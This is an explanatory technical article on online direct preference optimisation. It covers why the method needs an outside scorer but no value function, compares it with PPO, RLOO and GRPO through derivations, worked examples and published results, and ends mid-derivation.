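# Online DPO: what needing a reward model costs and what having no value function saves

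## Which models does each method of preference training need?

Online direct preference optimisation (online DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between its own responses. The model generates two or more answers to the same prompt, something outside the model ranks them, and an update raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Developers use this and other preference training methods late in a model's development, once it can predict text and follow instructions. The classical method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), runs four neural networks at once. Offline DPO, which dates from 2023, runs two. Online DPO usually runs three. It adds a reward model, which rates finished responses, to the two networks in offline DPO, but omits PPO's value function, which forecasts the rating of an unfinished response.

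### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

All these methods use preference pairs, each made up of one prompt, two responses, and a label for the better one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests a polite apology and a new deadline. The rejected one suggests saying "you were busy" and leaving the professor to deal with it.

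Such labels are noisy. The researchers behind *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) compared pairs of summaries themselves and agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A theory of preferences therefore has to predict probabilities, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

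where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. One way to arrive at this formula is to suppose that a person perceives each score with a random error and picks whichever response looks higher; errors of a particular shape (independent, with a Gumbel distribution) give exactly the expression above. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, a small fact on which the whole of DPO turns out to rest.

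A reward model is a network that estimates these hidden scores. Developers usually take a language model, attach a linear layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the labelled pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The trained network can score responses that no person has looked at.

### The RLHF objective

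Given a reward model, RLHF looks for the language model that solves

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the language model being trained, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training. The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference model. It is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the policy's own responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is about 150 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model (a log-ratio of 5) loses half a point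 of reward.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it learned from, so its scores mean little when the policy's outputs are very different. Second, without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Only the policy varies in this objective, while the reward model and the reference model are fixed (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025).

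Generating text means picking discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), and no gradient flows back from the reward through those picks, so the field turned to reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, used three steps: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training a reward model, and training with PPO against that reward model. Its labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

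### The four models of PPO

PPO uses four networks. The policy takes in a prompt and generates a response one token at a time, sampling each token from the probabilities it assigns to all possible next tokens. The reward model, which was trained earlier and stays frozen, takes in the prompt and the finished response and outputs one number. The reference model, also frozen, takes in the same text and outputs the probability it assigns to each token, which is used to compute the KL penalty. The critic takes in the prompt and the response so far and estimates, at every token, the reward still to come.

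PPO then subtracts the critic's estimate from the return the response received. The difference, called the advantage, determines whether the update makes each token more or less probable, and by how much. To limit how far one batch of responses can move the policy, PPO compares each token's new probability with its probability when the policy generated the response. It stops pushing a token's probability up or down once that push has moved the ratio of the two outside a narrow band around 1. A second loss moves the critic's estimates towards the returns it should have predicted. So PPO trains two networks, the policy and the critic, and both depend on the reward model's scores.

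### Reward model and value function

Newcomers often confuse the reward model with the value function because each is typically a language model with a small layer that outputs numbers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* initialized its value function as a copy of the reward model.

The numbers mean different things, though. A reward model rates a whole answer. A value function estimates, from a partly written answer, how much reward is still to be expected if the present policy finishes it:

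$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\textstyle\sum_{k \ge t} r_k \;\Big|\; s_t\Big],$$

with $s_t$ the prompt plus the response up to token $t$, and $r_k$ the reward at token $k$. (The general definition discounts later rewards; for language models the discount is normally switched off.) In RLHF almost all of these $r_k$ are zero apart from the KL penalty, because the reward model's score arrives only at the last token. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with an answer that ends with a reward of 0.73. Along the way the value estimates climb through 0.45, 0.55, 0.62, 0.68 and 0.71 before they reach 0.73. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the advantage shrinks from 0.28 at the first estimate to zero at the last.

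Reward models and value functions also learn from different data. A reward model is trained once on labelled pairs, while a value function learns from the policy's latest responses. The value function's targets move as the policy changes. For example, the same half-finished proof has a higher value once the policy has become good at finishing proofs. A standard reward model cannot simply replace a value function, because it has learned to score complete answers. Lambert warns that answers cut off by a length limit can produce unpredictable scores.

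The value function can be a critic, which is a separate network with its own weights, or a value head, which is a small output layer on the policy's own network. A value head adds very few parameters, but the value loss and the policy loss then both change the same underlying weights. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used a separate critic, as large as the policy, to prevent early value updates from partly destroying what the policy had learned in pretraining.

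### The DPO loss

PPO approaches the RLHF objective step by step, from samples. Rafailov and colleagues started from the observation that the objective has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

which is the reference model with extra weight on high-reward responses. The normalising factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute, so the formula is of little direct use. Solved for the reward, it becomes

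$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Now the small fact about Bradley-Terry pays off. Only the gap between two scores matters, both responses answer the same prompt, and so the awkward $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ turns the reward model's loss into a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

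The implicit reward of a response is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and, after some updates, the log-ratio is 2 for the preferred response and −3 for the rejected one, the implicit rewards differ by 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. Pairs that the implicit reward still ranks incorrectly get the largest weight in the gradient. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

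In RLHF, the reward model rates responses that nobody has labelled. Offline DPO doesn't need a reward model because it generates no new responses, and every pair in its dataset is already labelled. Besides the labelled pairs, its loss needs only the probabilities of the two responses in each pair under the policy and the reference model.

The loss constrains the gap between the probabilities of the two responses, but not how high either probability is. Lambert describes how training often lowers both, the rejected response's faster, which may shift probability towards text that appears in neither response. He cautiously suggests this as one possible reason why methods that train on fresh responses can do better.

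### Offline, semi-online and online training

The DPO loss can be computed on preference pairs from any source. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the usual definitions, in which training is online when the policy itself generates the responses during training, and offline when the responses are a fixed set collected beforehand. DPO in its original form is offline, although its recipe aims to keep the pairs close to what the policy would generate by sampling them from the reference model. Public datasets often contain responses from a model that is not available. In that case Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a reference model on the preferred responses, to reduce the mismatch between it and the model that generated the data.

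Online DPO uses the same loss as DPO but replaces the fixed dataset with preference pairs created during training. At each step, the current policy generates responses to a prompt, a scorer ranks them, and the policy is updated on the resulting pair. The scorer is needed because newly generated responses have no preference labels. It is usually a reward model, but it can also be a second language model acting as judge, a program that checks answers (a verifier), or a person.

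Semi-online, or iterative, DPO refreshes the weights of the copy of the policy that generates responses only every so many updates, or once per round. Between refreshes, it trains on stale samples, which are responses from an earlier version of the policy. This puts it between online DPO, which refreshes the weights after every update, and offline DPO, which never does. PPO is rarely online in the strictest sense, since it commonly takes one to four gradient steps on each batch of responses.

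The word "offline" can mislead in older papers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* calls its setting offline because its labellers received comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, but its policy still learned by PPO on summaries it generated during training.

### Where RLOO and GRPO fit

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), two relatives of PPO, also need no value function. Both generate several responses to each prompt and use the group's average reward where PPO uses the value function's estimate. If four responses have rewards 6, 3, 2 and 1, RLOO compares each response with the average of the other three, so the best one gets an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4 and the second gets 3 − 3 = 0. GRPO subtracts the average of all four, which gives 3 for the best response, and then divides by the group's standard deviation. In the standard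 form of either method, every token of a response receives the same advantage.

Given the best and worst of those four responses, online DPO would use only the fact that one beat the other, so a judge that picks the winner is enough. RLOO and GRPO need a number for each response, but like online DPO, they generate responses during training, need a scorer, and have no value function to train.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts four models in memory for classical RLHF and two for offline DPO. Counted the same way, online DPO with a reward model has three, as do RLOO and GRPO with a reward model and a KL penalty. Lambert notes that many recent set-ups for training reasoning turn the penalty off, which removes the need for a reference model. The last column of the table counts only the networks that change during policy training, so it excludes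 a reward model trained beforehand.

| Method | Generates during training | Needs a scorer | Needs a value function | Number of trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No | No | No | 1 |
| Online DPO | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| RLOO / GRPO | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 with a separate critic, 1 with a value head |

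## Why does online DPO need an outside scorer?

Freshly generated pairs have no labels, so online DPO needs a scorer to decide which response is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$. Apart from the choice of prompts, this one bit per pair is the only new information about what people want that the policy receives during training.

### One iteration of online DPO

Suppose the task is to summarise Reddit posts, the scorer is a reward model, and $\beta$ is 0.1. One iteration then runs as follows.

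1. Draw a prompt. The dataset needs to contain only prompts, according to Hugging Face's *Online DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used open-source implementation.
2. Sample two summaries from the current policy, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Score both. The reward model gives the first summary 2.0 and the second 1.2.
4. Label the first summary chosen ($y_w$) and the second rejected ($y_l$). The size of the gap plays no further part.
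5. Compute the loss from the probability of each summary under the policy and the reference model. Say the log-ratio is 1 for the chosen summary and 3 for the rejected one. The implicit rewards are then 0.1 and 0.3, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(-0.2) \approx 0.80$.
6. Update the policy so that the chosen summary gains probability relative to the rejected one, then draw the next prompt.

The policy's weights influence this loss in two ways. They set the probabilities in step 5, and they also affected which summaries were sampled in step 2, and so which labels were possible. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which Hugging Face credits with online DPO, ignores the second influence. It treats the labelled pair as fixed data. Because no gradient passes through the sampling or the scoring, the scorer can be anything that returns a ranking.

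### Why the policy cannot label its own pairs

DPO gives every response an implicit reward, but labels taken from that reward always match its own ranking. Training on them can make the policy more certain of how it ranks a pair, but gives no reason to reverse the ranking. In the example, the implicit reward is higher for the second summary (0.3 against 0.1), while the reward model scores the first higher. If the policy's implicit reward supplied the label, the second summary would become $y_w$, the loss would be $-\log\sigma(0.2) \approx 0.60$, and the update would widen the gap in favour of the summary that the reward model scores lower. At the first step, the implicit reward cannot rank responses at all, because it is zero for every response.

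Random labels do not help either. Let $p$ be the probability, according to the implicit reward and the Bradley-Terry formula, that the first response is better, and draw the label with that probability. The derivative of the loss with respect to the implicit-reward gap is $-(1-p)$ when the first response gets the chosen label and $p$ when the second does. On average this gives

$$p \cdot \big[-(1-p)\big] + (1-p)\cdot p = 0,$$

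so the labels cancel out and the policy learns nothing from them.

Hugging Face's trainer logs the two kinds of reward separately. One metric is the gap between the outside reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses. Another is the accuracy of the implicit reward, which is how often it ranks a pair the same way as the outside model. If the implicit reward were used to label the pairs, that accuracy would be 100% by construction and therefore uninformative.

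### Attempts to remove the outside scorer

Several methods nevertheless train a policy on its own labels. Some of them improve the policy because information about preferences comes from another source.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used the implicit reward to label fresh responses. They started from models already trained with one round of offline DPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. In each new round, they sampled several responses per prompt and measured how much more probable each had become between the previous two versions of the policy. They labeled the response with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. Each round therefore pushes the policy further in the direction of its previous training and extends that direction to new responses. The length-corrected win rate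 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares answers with those of a baseline model, rose by 8.0 points for one model and 9.4 for another.

Without a length penalty, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, so Chen and colleagues subtracted one that brought the difference close to zero. They also mixed the original preference pairs back into each round, because the implicit reward only approximates human preferences. They report results competitive with scalar reward models trained on the same initial data, which is plausible because the implicit reward and such a reward model both generalise from the same labelled pairs.

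*SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) combines labels drawn from the policy's own preference probabilities with labels from an offline preference dataset. It also keeps gradient terms that Guo and colleagues drop, which account for how the policy's weights affect the sampling and the labels. These terms do not remove the circularity. For a pair that the policy labels entirely by itself, SAIL maximises, on average, $p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's probability of preferring the first response. This is lowest when the policy is undecided ($p = 0.5$) and rises as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, whichever response is actually better, so corrections to the ranking have to come from the labelled dataset.

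The experiments fit this reading. With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, self-labelling worked best when 30% of the training examples came from pairs that the policy had both generated and labelled, and a larger share could make training unstable. This set-up improved the win rate over standard DPO by 11.6%, about the same as a version in which a reward model labelled the fresh pairs (11.4%). It added 86% to DPO's training time, while the reward-model version added 189%. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, self-labelling had a higher win rate than the reward-model version (50.4% against 47.2%, with DPO at 39.1%) but a lower score on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions graded by GPT-4 (8.33 against 8.61 out of 10). Ding and colleagues describe self-labelling as faster but less robust.

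*On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that training converges on a version of SAIL's objective with an added KL penalty. But reaching the optimum of an objective doesn't guarantee that its labels were right. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses an outside source of preferences and optimises for the worst case among all sources within a set distance of it, so the scorer can be somewhat wrong.

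In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) prompted the policy to grade its own responses out of five. These grades can differ from the implicit reward because judging an answer is a different task from generating it. They started from Llama 2 70B, sampled four responses per prompt, averaged three grades for each, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, discarding ties. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 20.4% over two rounds of DPO.

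No separate model scored the training pairs, but a good deal of outside information went in:

- 3,200 instructions with human-written answers
- 1,630 worked examples of grading, which Yuan and colleagues kept only if the grades agreed with human rankings
- a written list of grading criteria
- new prompts from a fixed Llama 2-Chat model
- comparisons by Claude 2 on validation prompts, which determined when to stop training

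The grading examples improved the judge most, raising its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two rounds of self-training added another 3 points. The grading criteria also mattered, since the model that scored 65.1% scored only 26.6% with a different grading prompt.

The gains were smaller in mathematics and reasoning than in other subjects, and average response length more than doubled, from 1,092 to 2,552. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as weak in mathematics, and has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler case in which the reward is the policy's own log-probability for a response. Training then moves probability towards responses that were already probable, as in the circular case.

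### Types of scorer

Most set-ups keep an outside scorer, and the choice depends largely on what a developer already has.

| Scorer | Output | What it requires | Work per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | A number for each response | Labelled preference pairs and a separate training run | Two passes through a frozen network |
| Trained pairwise judge | The better of two responses | Labelled preference pairs and a separate training run | One comparison, or two to cancel order effects |
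| Prompted LLM annotator | A preference or a grade | A capable LLM and written criteria | Two passes, often through a model much larger than the policy |
| Rule-based verifier | Right or wrong | Tasks with checkable answers | Usually very little |
| People | The better of two responses | Labellers on hand throughout training | By far the most |

A scalar reward model is convenient when the policy generates more than two responses. For example, eight responses need eight scores, whereas comparing every pair takes 28 judgements. However, the reward model can go out of date when the policy's responses no longer resemble those the model learned from. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) call such a model "stale" in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Retraining it on newer responses helps, but takes time.

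A prompted LLM needs no preference data or training run of its own, and a developer can change what it rewards by rewriting the prompt. However, the order of the two responses can affect which one it picks, especially in smaller models. To reduce this position bias, Lee and colleagues query the LLM twice, with the order reversed the second time, and average the results. They estimate that LLM labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. People remain the most direct source of human preferences, but online DPO uses labels very quickly. Guo and colleagues saw a model's behaviour change visibly after about 2,000 training steps, which took some 256,000 samples.

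A verifier, which might compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run a program against tests, can replace the reward model as the scorer, but the policy still cannot label its own pairs. The verifier returns only right or wrong, so a prompt whose responses are all right or all wrong yields no pair. If each response is correct with probability $q$, independently of the others, two samples give a usable pair with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is never more than one half. At 90% accuracy it is 18%. Sampling eight responses raises it to 57% but requires generating four times as many responses. The problem therefore worsens as the policy nears perfect accuracy on its prompts, and it is just as bad on prompts that are far too hard.

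Hugging Face's trainer accepts either a pairwise judge or reward functions, but not both. A reward function can be a model or ordinary code. If there are several, the trainer adds their scores.

### Guo and colleagues' experiments with online AI feedback

Guo and colleagues used a prompted LLM as the annotator and called the approach online AI feedback (OAIF). The policy was a supervised fine-tuned PaLM 2-XS, the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 that they used, and the annotator was the much larger PaLM 2-L. The annotator was given two responses labelled 1 and 2 and produced a probability for each label. Guo and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and averaged each response's probabilities. They tested the method on TL;DR, the Reddit summarisation task, and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations. Offline DPO trained on the human preferences that came with the same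 prompts.

Human raters preferred online DPO to offline DPO on all three tasks. On TL;DR, online DPO won 63.7% of comparisons and lost 7.7%, with the rest tied. It won 58.6% and lost 20.2% on helpfulness, and won 60.3% and lost 3.8% on harmlessness. Online versions of IPO and SLiC, two other losses for preference pairs, also won 64.8% and 71.4% of comparisons with their offline counterparts on TL;DR.

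The training curves suggest one reason. With Gemini Pro, another Google model, as the automatic judge, offline DPO's win rate against the starting model fell sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising. Guo and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting on the fixed dataset. They used the best version of each model for the human comparisons, so training the offline model for too long does not by itself explain the results above.

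In a four-way comparison on TL;DR, human raters chose online DPO's summary 58% of the time, offline DPO's 7%, RLHF's 6% and RLAIF's 3%, and the remaining 26% were ties. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, follows the same steps as RLHF but trains the reward model on an LLM's labels. Online DPO's summaries were longer, which raters often like, but they also received higher quality scores than other methods' summaries of similar length.

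Guo and colleagues also showed that the annotator's prompt directly shapes the policy. When they asked the annotator to prefer "helpful and very short" answers, the average response on the helpfulness task fell from about 120 tokens to about 40. Human quality ratings fell from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, just above the starting model's 3.19.

The annotator's size mattered a great deal. The table gives online DPO's win rates on TL;DR, judged by Gemini Pro, with the policy fixed at PaLM 2-XS.

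| Annotator | Against starting model | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

With the XS annotator, online DPO still improved on the starting model but lost to offline DPO, which used human labels. A weak scorer can therefore cancel the benefit of training on fresh responses. Human raters saw a smaller difference, giving online DPO an average quality score of 3.41 and offline DPO 3.46. Online DPO can also win with a small annotator. When Guo and colleagues trained the larger PaLM 2-S on the helpfulness task with labels from PaLM 2-XS, online DPO won 59.4% of comparisons with offline DPO.

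### How much of the result comes from the scorer?

The loss was not the only difference between online DPO and RLAIF. PaLM 2-L labelled every new pair during online DPO training, whereas RLAIF used a frozen reward model trained beforehand on PaLM 2-L's labels. Guo and colleagues overlook this difference when they conclude that only the learning procedures differed because PaLM 2-L labelled the data for both.

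Guo and colleagues ran a control that separates the effect of the training method from that of the scorer. They trained a policy with online DPO but used RLAIF's reward model as the scorer. This policy beat RLAIF by an unreported margin, so online DPO did better than the reinforcement-learning procedure it replaced when both used the same scorer. But the policy won less than 30% of comparisons against one trained with the same online DPO loss and PaLM 2-L as the annotator, a difference due to the scorer alone.

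Most of the advantage over RLAIF therefore probably came from the scorer. The annotator results also suggest this, since replacing XS with L while keeping the same loss raised the win rate against RLAIF from 41.3% to 82.4%. Calculating the scorer's exact share would require the missing margin. The comparison with offline DPO doesn't isolate the scorer's effect either, because the online version had both fresh responses and a different source of labels.

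Guo and colleagues cite the control run as evidence that LLMs make better online scorers than reward models. But the scorers probably differed in size as well as type. Guo and colleagues followed the training procedures of Lee and colleagues, who built all their reward models from PaLM 2-XS, so the control run most likely compared a small reward model with a far larger LLM. Lee and colleagues ran a fairer test of the type of scorer, although with reinforcement learning rather than DPO. In one run PaLM 2-XS scored each summary directly, and in the other it labelled the data for a reward model of the same size. Human raters preferred the policy trained on direct scores 60% of the time, so direct scoring still had an advantage, but a much smaller one than in the control run.

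### Later evidence on judges and reward models

An LLM can compare two responses directly, as in OAIF, or grade each one separately. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of both methods with ten LLMs on the three tasks that Guo and colleagues used. Separate grades agreed with human preferences more often in every test, though sometimes by only a fraction of a point. On TL;DR, Llama 3.1 405B agreed with people 79.3% of the time when grading and 72.8% when comparing directly. On harmlessness, GPT-4 agreed with them 79.1% of the time when grading but only 55.6% when comparing directly, not far above chance. Online DPO can use grades just as easily, by treating the response with the higher grade as the preferred one.

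He and colleagues also repeated the comparison of online and offline DPO, with an LLM labelling the online pairs. On TL;DR, online DPO beat the reference summaries 78.5% of the time, compared with 67.2% for offline DPO. It also did better on the other two tasks, although on helpfulness its answers were more than twice as long.

A trained reward model can also be a good enough scorer. Hugging Face used one to train Pythia models, a family of open language models, on TL;DR. With GPT-4 as judge, online DPO beat the human-written reference summaries more often than offline DPO did: 54.2% versus 42.2% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 74.6% versus 51.7% at 2.8 billion, and 79.6% versus 70.1% at 6.9 billion.

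LLM judges also make errors. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they tend to favour models similar to themselves and sometimes invent criteria. In online DPO both responses come from the same policy, so a judge cannot favour one model over another, but it may still prefer the response closer to its own style. Over thousands of updates, the policy would then drift towards that style.

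## Why can online DPO do without a value function?

PPO's value function estimates how much reward to expect on a given prompt, so that training can distinguish a good result on a hard prompt from a poor result on an easy one. It also helps divide a single final reward among the many tokens of a response. Online DPO doesn't need the estimate because it compares two responses to the same prompt, so whatever the prompt contributes to their rewards cancels out. It also doesn't divide the reward among tokens.

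### Baselines and the policy gradient

The simplest way to raise a policy's average reward is to sample a response, score it, and move the weights in the direction

$$r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

which is the reward times the change in weights that makes the response more probable. This method, REINFORCE, is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose a policy picks one of two answers with equal probability, their rewards are 11 and 10, and the only weight is the log-odds of the better answer. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for the better answer and −0.5 for the other, so an update is either 5.5 or −5.0. The average is 0.25, about a twentieth of the size of any single update.

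Subtracting a baseline $b(x)$ from the reward removes most of this noise:

$$\big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

With a baseline of 10.5, both answers in the example give an update of 0.25. The average update is the same for any baseline that does not depend on the response, because probabilities sum to one, so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] = 0$ and the baseline term averages to zero.

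Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* that a running mean of past rewards is a simple baseline that needs no extra network. But it is too low for easy prompts and too high for hard ones. PPO instead trains a value function to estimate a separate baseline for each prompt and each partly written response.

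### Generalised advantage estimation

The value estimates for partly written responses are what let PPO spread one final reward over many tokens. Each new token changes the reward that the critic expects. With no discounting, the change is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

that is, any reward received at this token, plus the value estimate after it, minus the estimate before it. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) then gives each token the advantage

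$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

A token gets credit for the change it caused and for all later changes, whose weight is multiplied by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 at each further step.

In Lambert's example of an answer with a final reward of 0.73, the value estimate starts at 0.45 and rises by 0.10, 0.07, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02. If $\lambda = 1$, the first token gets credit for the whole rise of 0.28. It gets 0.26 if $\lambda = 0.95$, and only its own 0.10 if $\lambda = 0$. Lowering $\lambda$ makes the update depend more on the critic and less on the final reward. This reduces the noise, since the final reward depends on every later token, but it biases the update if the critic is wrong.

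### How the value of the prompt cancels

The term that cancels in the derivation of DPO, $\beta \log Z(x)$, is more than a normalising constant. Rearranging the formula that links the reward to the best policy gives

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \log Z(x).$$

The left-hand side is the reward of a response minus its KL penalty under the best policy. The right-hand side does not depend on the response, so the penalised reward is the same for every response, and its average is $\beta \log Z(x)$ too. That average is the highest score that any policy can reach on this prompt. Reinforcement learning has a name for it, the optimal soft value $V^*(x)$, where "soft" refers to the KL penalty. The best policy's implicit reward is therefore

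$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V^*(x),$$

which is a reward with a baseline already subtracted.

For example, an easy prompt might have only two possible responses, with rewards 2.0 and 1.2, that are equally probable under the reference model. If $\beta = 0.1$, the soft value is 1.93, and the implicit rewards under the best policy are 0.07 and −0.73. If a hard prompt also has two equally probable responses, but with rewards −3.0 and −3.8, the soft value is −3.07 and the implicit rewards are again 0.07 and −0.73.

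A real prompt has too many possible responses for anyone to calculate its soft value, but DPO doesn't need it because it cancels out of the difference between the two implicit rewards. That difference is 0.8 on both prompts.

PPO's critic estimates the value of a prompt under the current policy, which is lower than $V^*(x)$ until training reaches the optimum. This gap does not affect a comparison between two finished responses to the same prompt, because any term that depends only on the prompt cancels. The critic's estimates partway through a response do not cancel, because the two responses have diverged by then, and online DPO has no substitute for them.

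The cancellation also removes reward terms that a developer might want to keep. For instance, a bonus for making the two responses different adds the same amount to both rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that GRPO with two responses computes the same advantages with such a bonus as without it. The bonus has no effect in online DPO either, because it cannot change which response ranks higher.

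Both responses must also start from the same situation. This is easy to arrange for a written prompt but hard for an agent that works on a live service, where the first attempt may change the system before the second begins. *Follow the Winners* (De Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) gives the example of a security investigation whose starting state is impractical to recreate. A learned value function still has an advantage in such cases because it can evaluate a single attempt.

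### The gradients of RLOO and online DPO

RLOO uses the same cancellation but keeps the rewards as numbers. With two samples, each response's reward is the baseline for the other, and the update is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_1 - r_2)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big].$$

If the scorer ranks $y_1$ above $y_2$, the online DPO update is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big],$$

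where $m$ is the implicit reward margin, the implicit reward of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$. The bracket is identical in both. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, and the two methods differ only in the weight in front of it.

The easy and hard prompts above show why neither RLOO nor online DPO needs a learned baseline. REINFORCE without a baseline would make both responses to the easy prompt more probable, because their rewards are positive, and both responses to the hard prompt less probable. PPO can learn from a single response per prompt, but it needs a critic to estimate the expected reward so that −3.0 counts as a good result on the hard prompt. The rewards of the two responses differ by 0.8 on both prompts, so RLOO gives each pair a weight of 0.4. Online DPO gives each pair a weight of $0.1 \times \sigma(0) = 0.05$ at the first step, when the implicit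 margin is still zero.

The other response's reward is a noisy baseline, though. Because it comes from the same policy, it equals the value of the prompt on average, but any single draw may be far off. If rewards on a prompt have variance $v$, the difference between two of them has variance $2v$, whereas subtracting the exact value would leave only $v$. A real critic is never exact, so which baseline is noisier in practice depends on how accurate the critic is.

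Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, explain why a pair can still work well. A model's two responses to the same prompt tend to have positively correlated gradients, so subtracting one gradient from the other removes some of their shared noise. If the correlation is $\rho$ and the subtracted gradient has the ideal weight, the variance falls by a fraction $\rho^2$. For example, a correlation of 0.6 would cut the variance by 36%. Wu and colleagues warn that the benefit may disappear when samples are unrelated, as when training starts from a random network.

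### The link between GRPO and DPO

Several recent papers extend this comparison to GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, prove the link for rewards of 0 or 1 and updates without clipping. They take a group of $K$ responses, of which $c$ are correct, and show that GRPO's gradient is

$$\frac{\sqrt{c\,(K-c)}}{K}\;\mathbb{E}_{y^+,\,y^-}\big[g(y^+) - g(y^-)\big],$$

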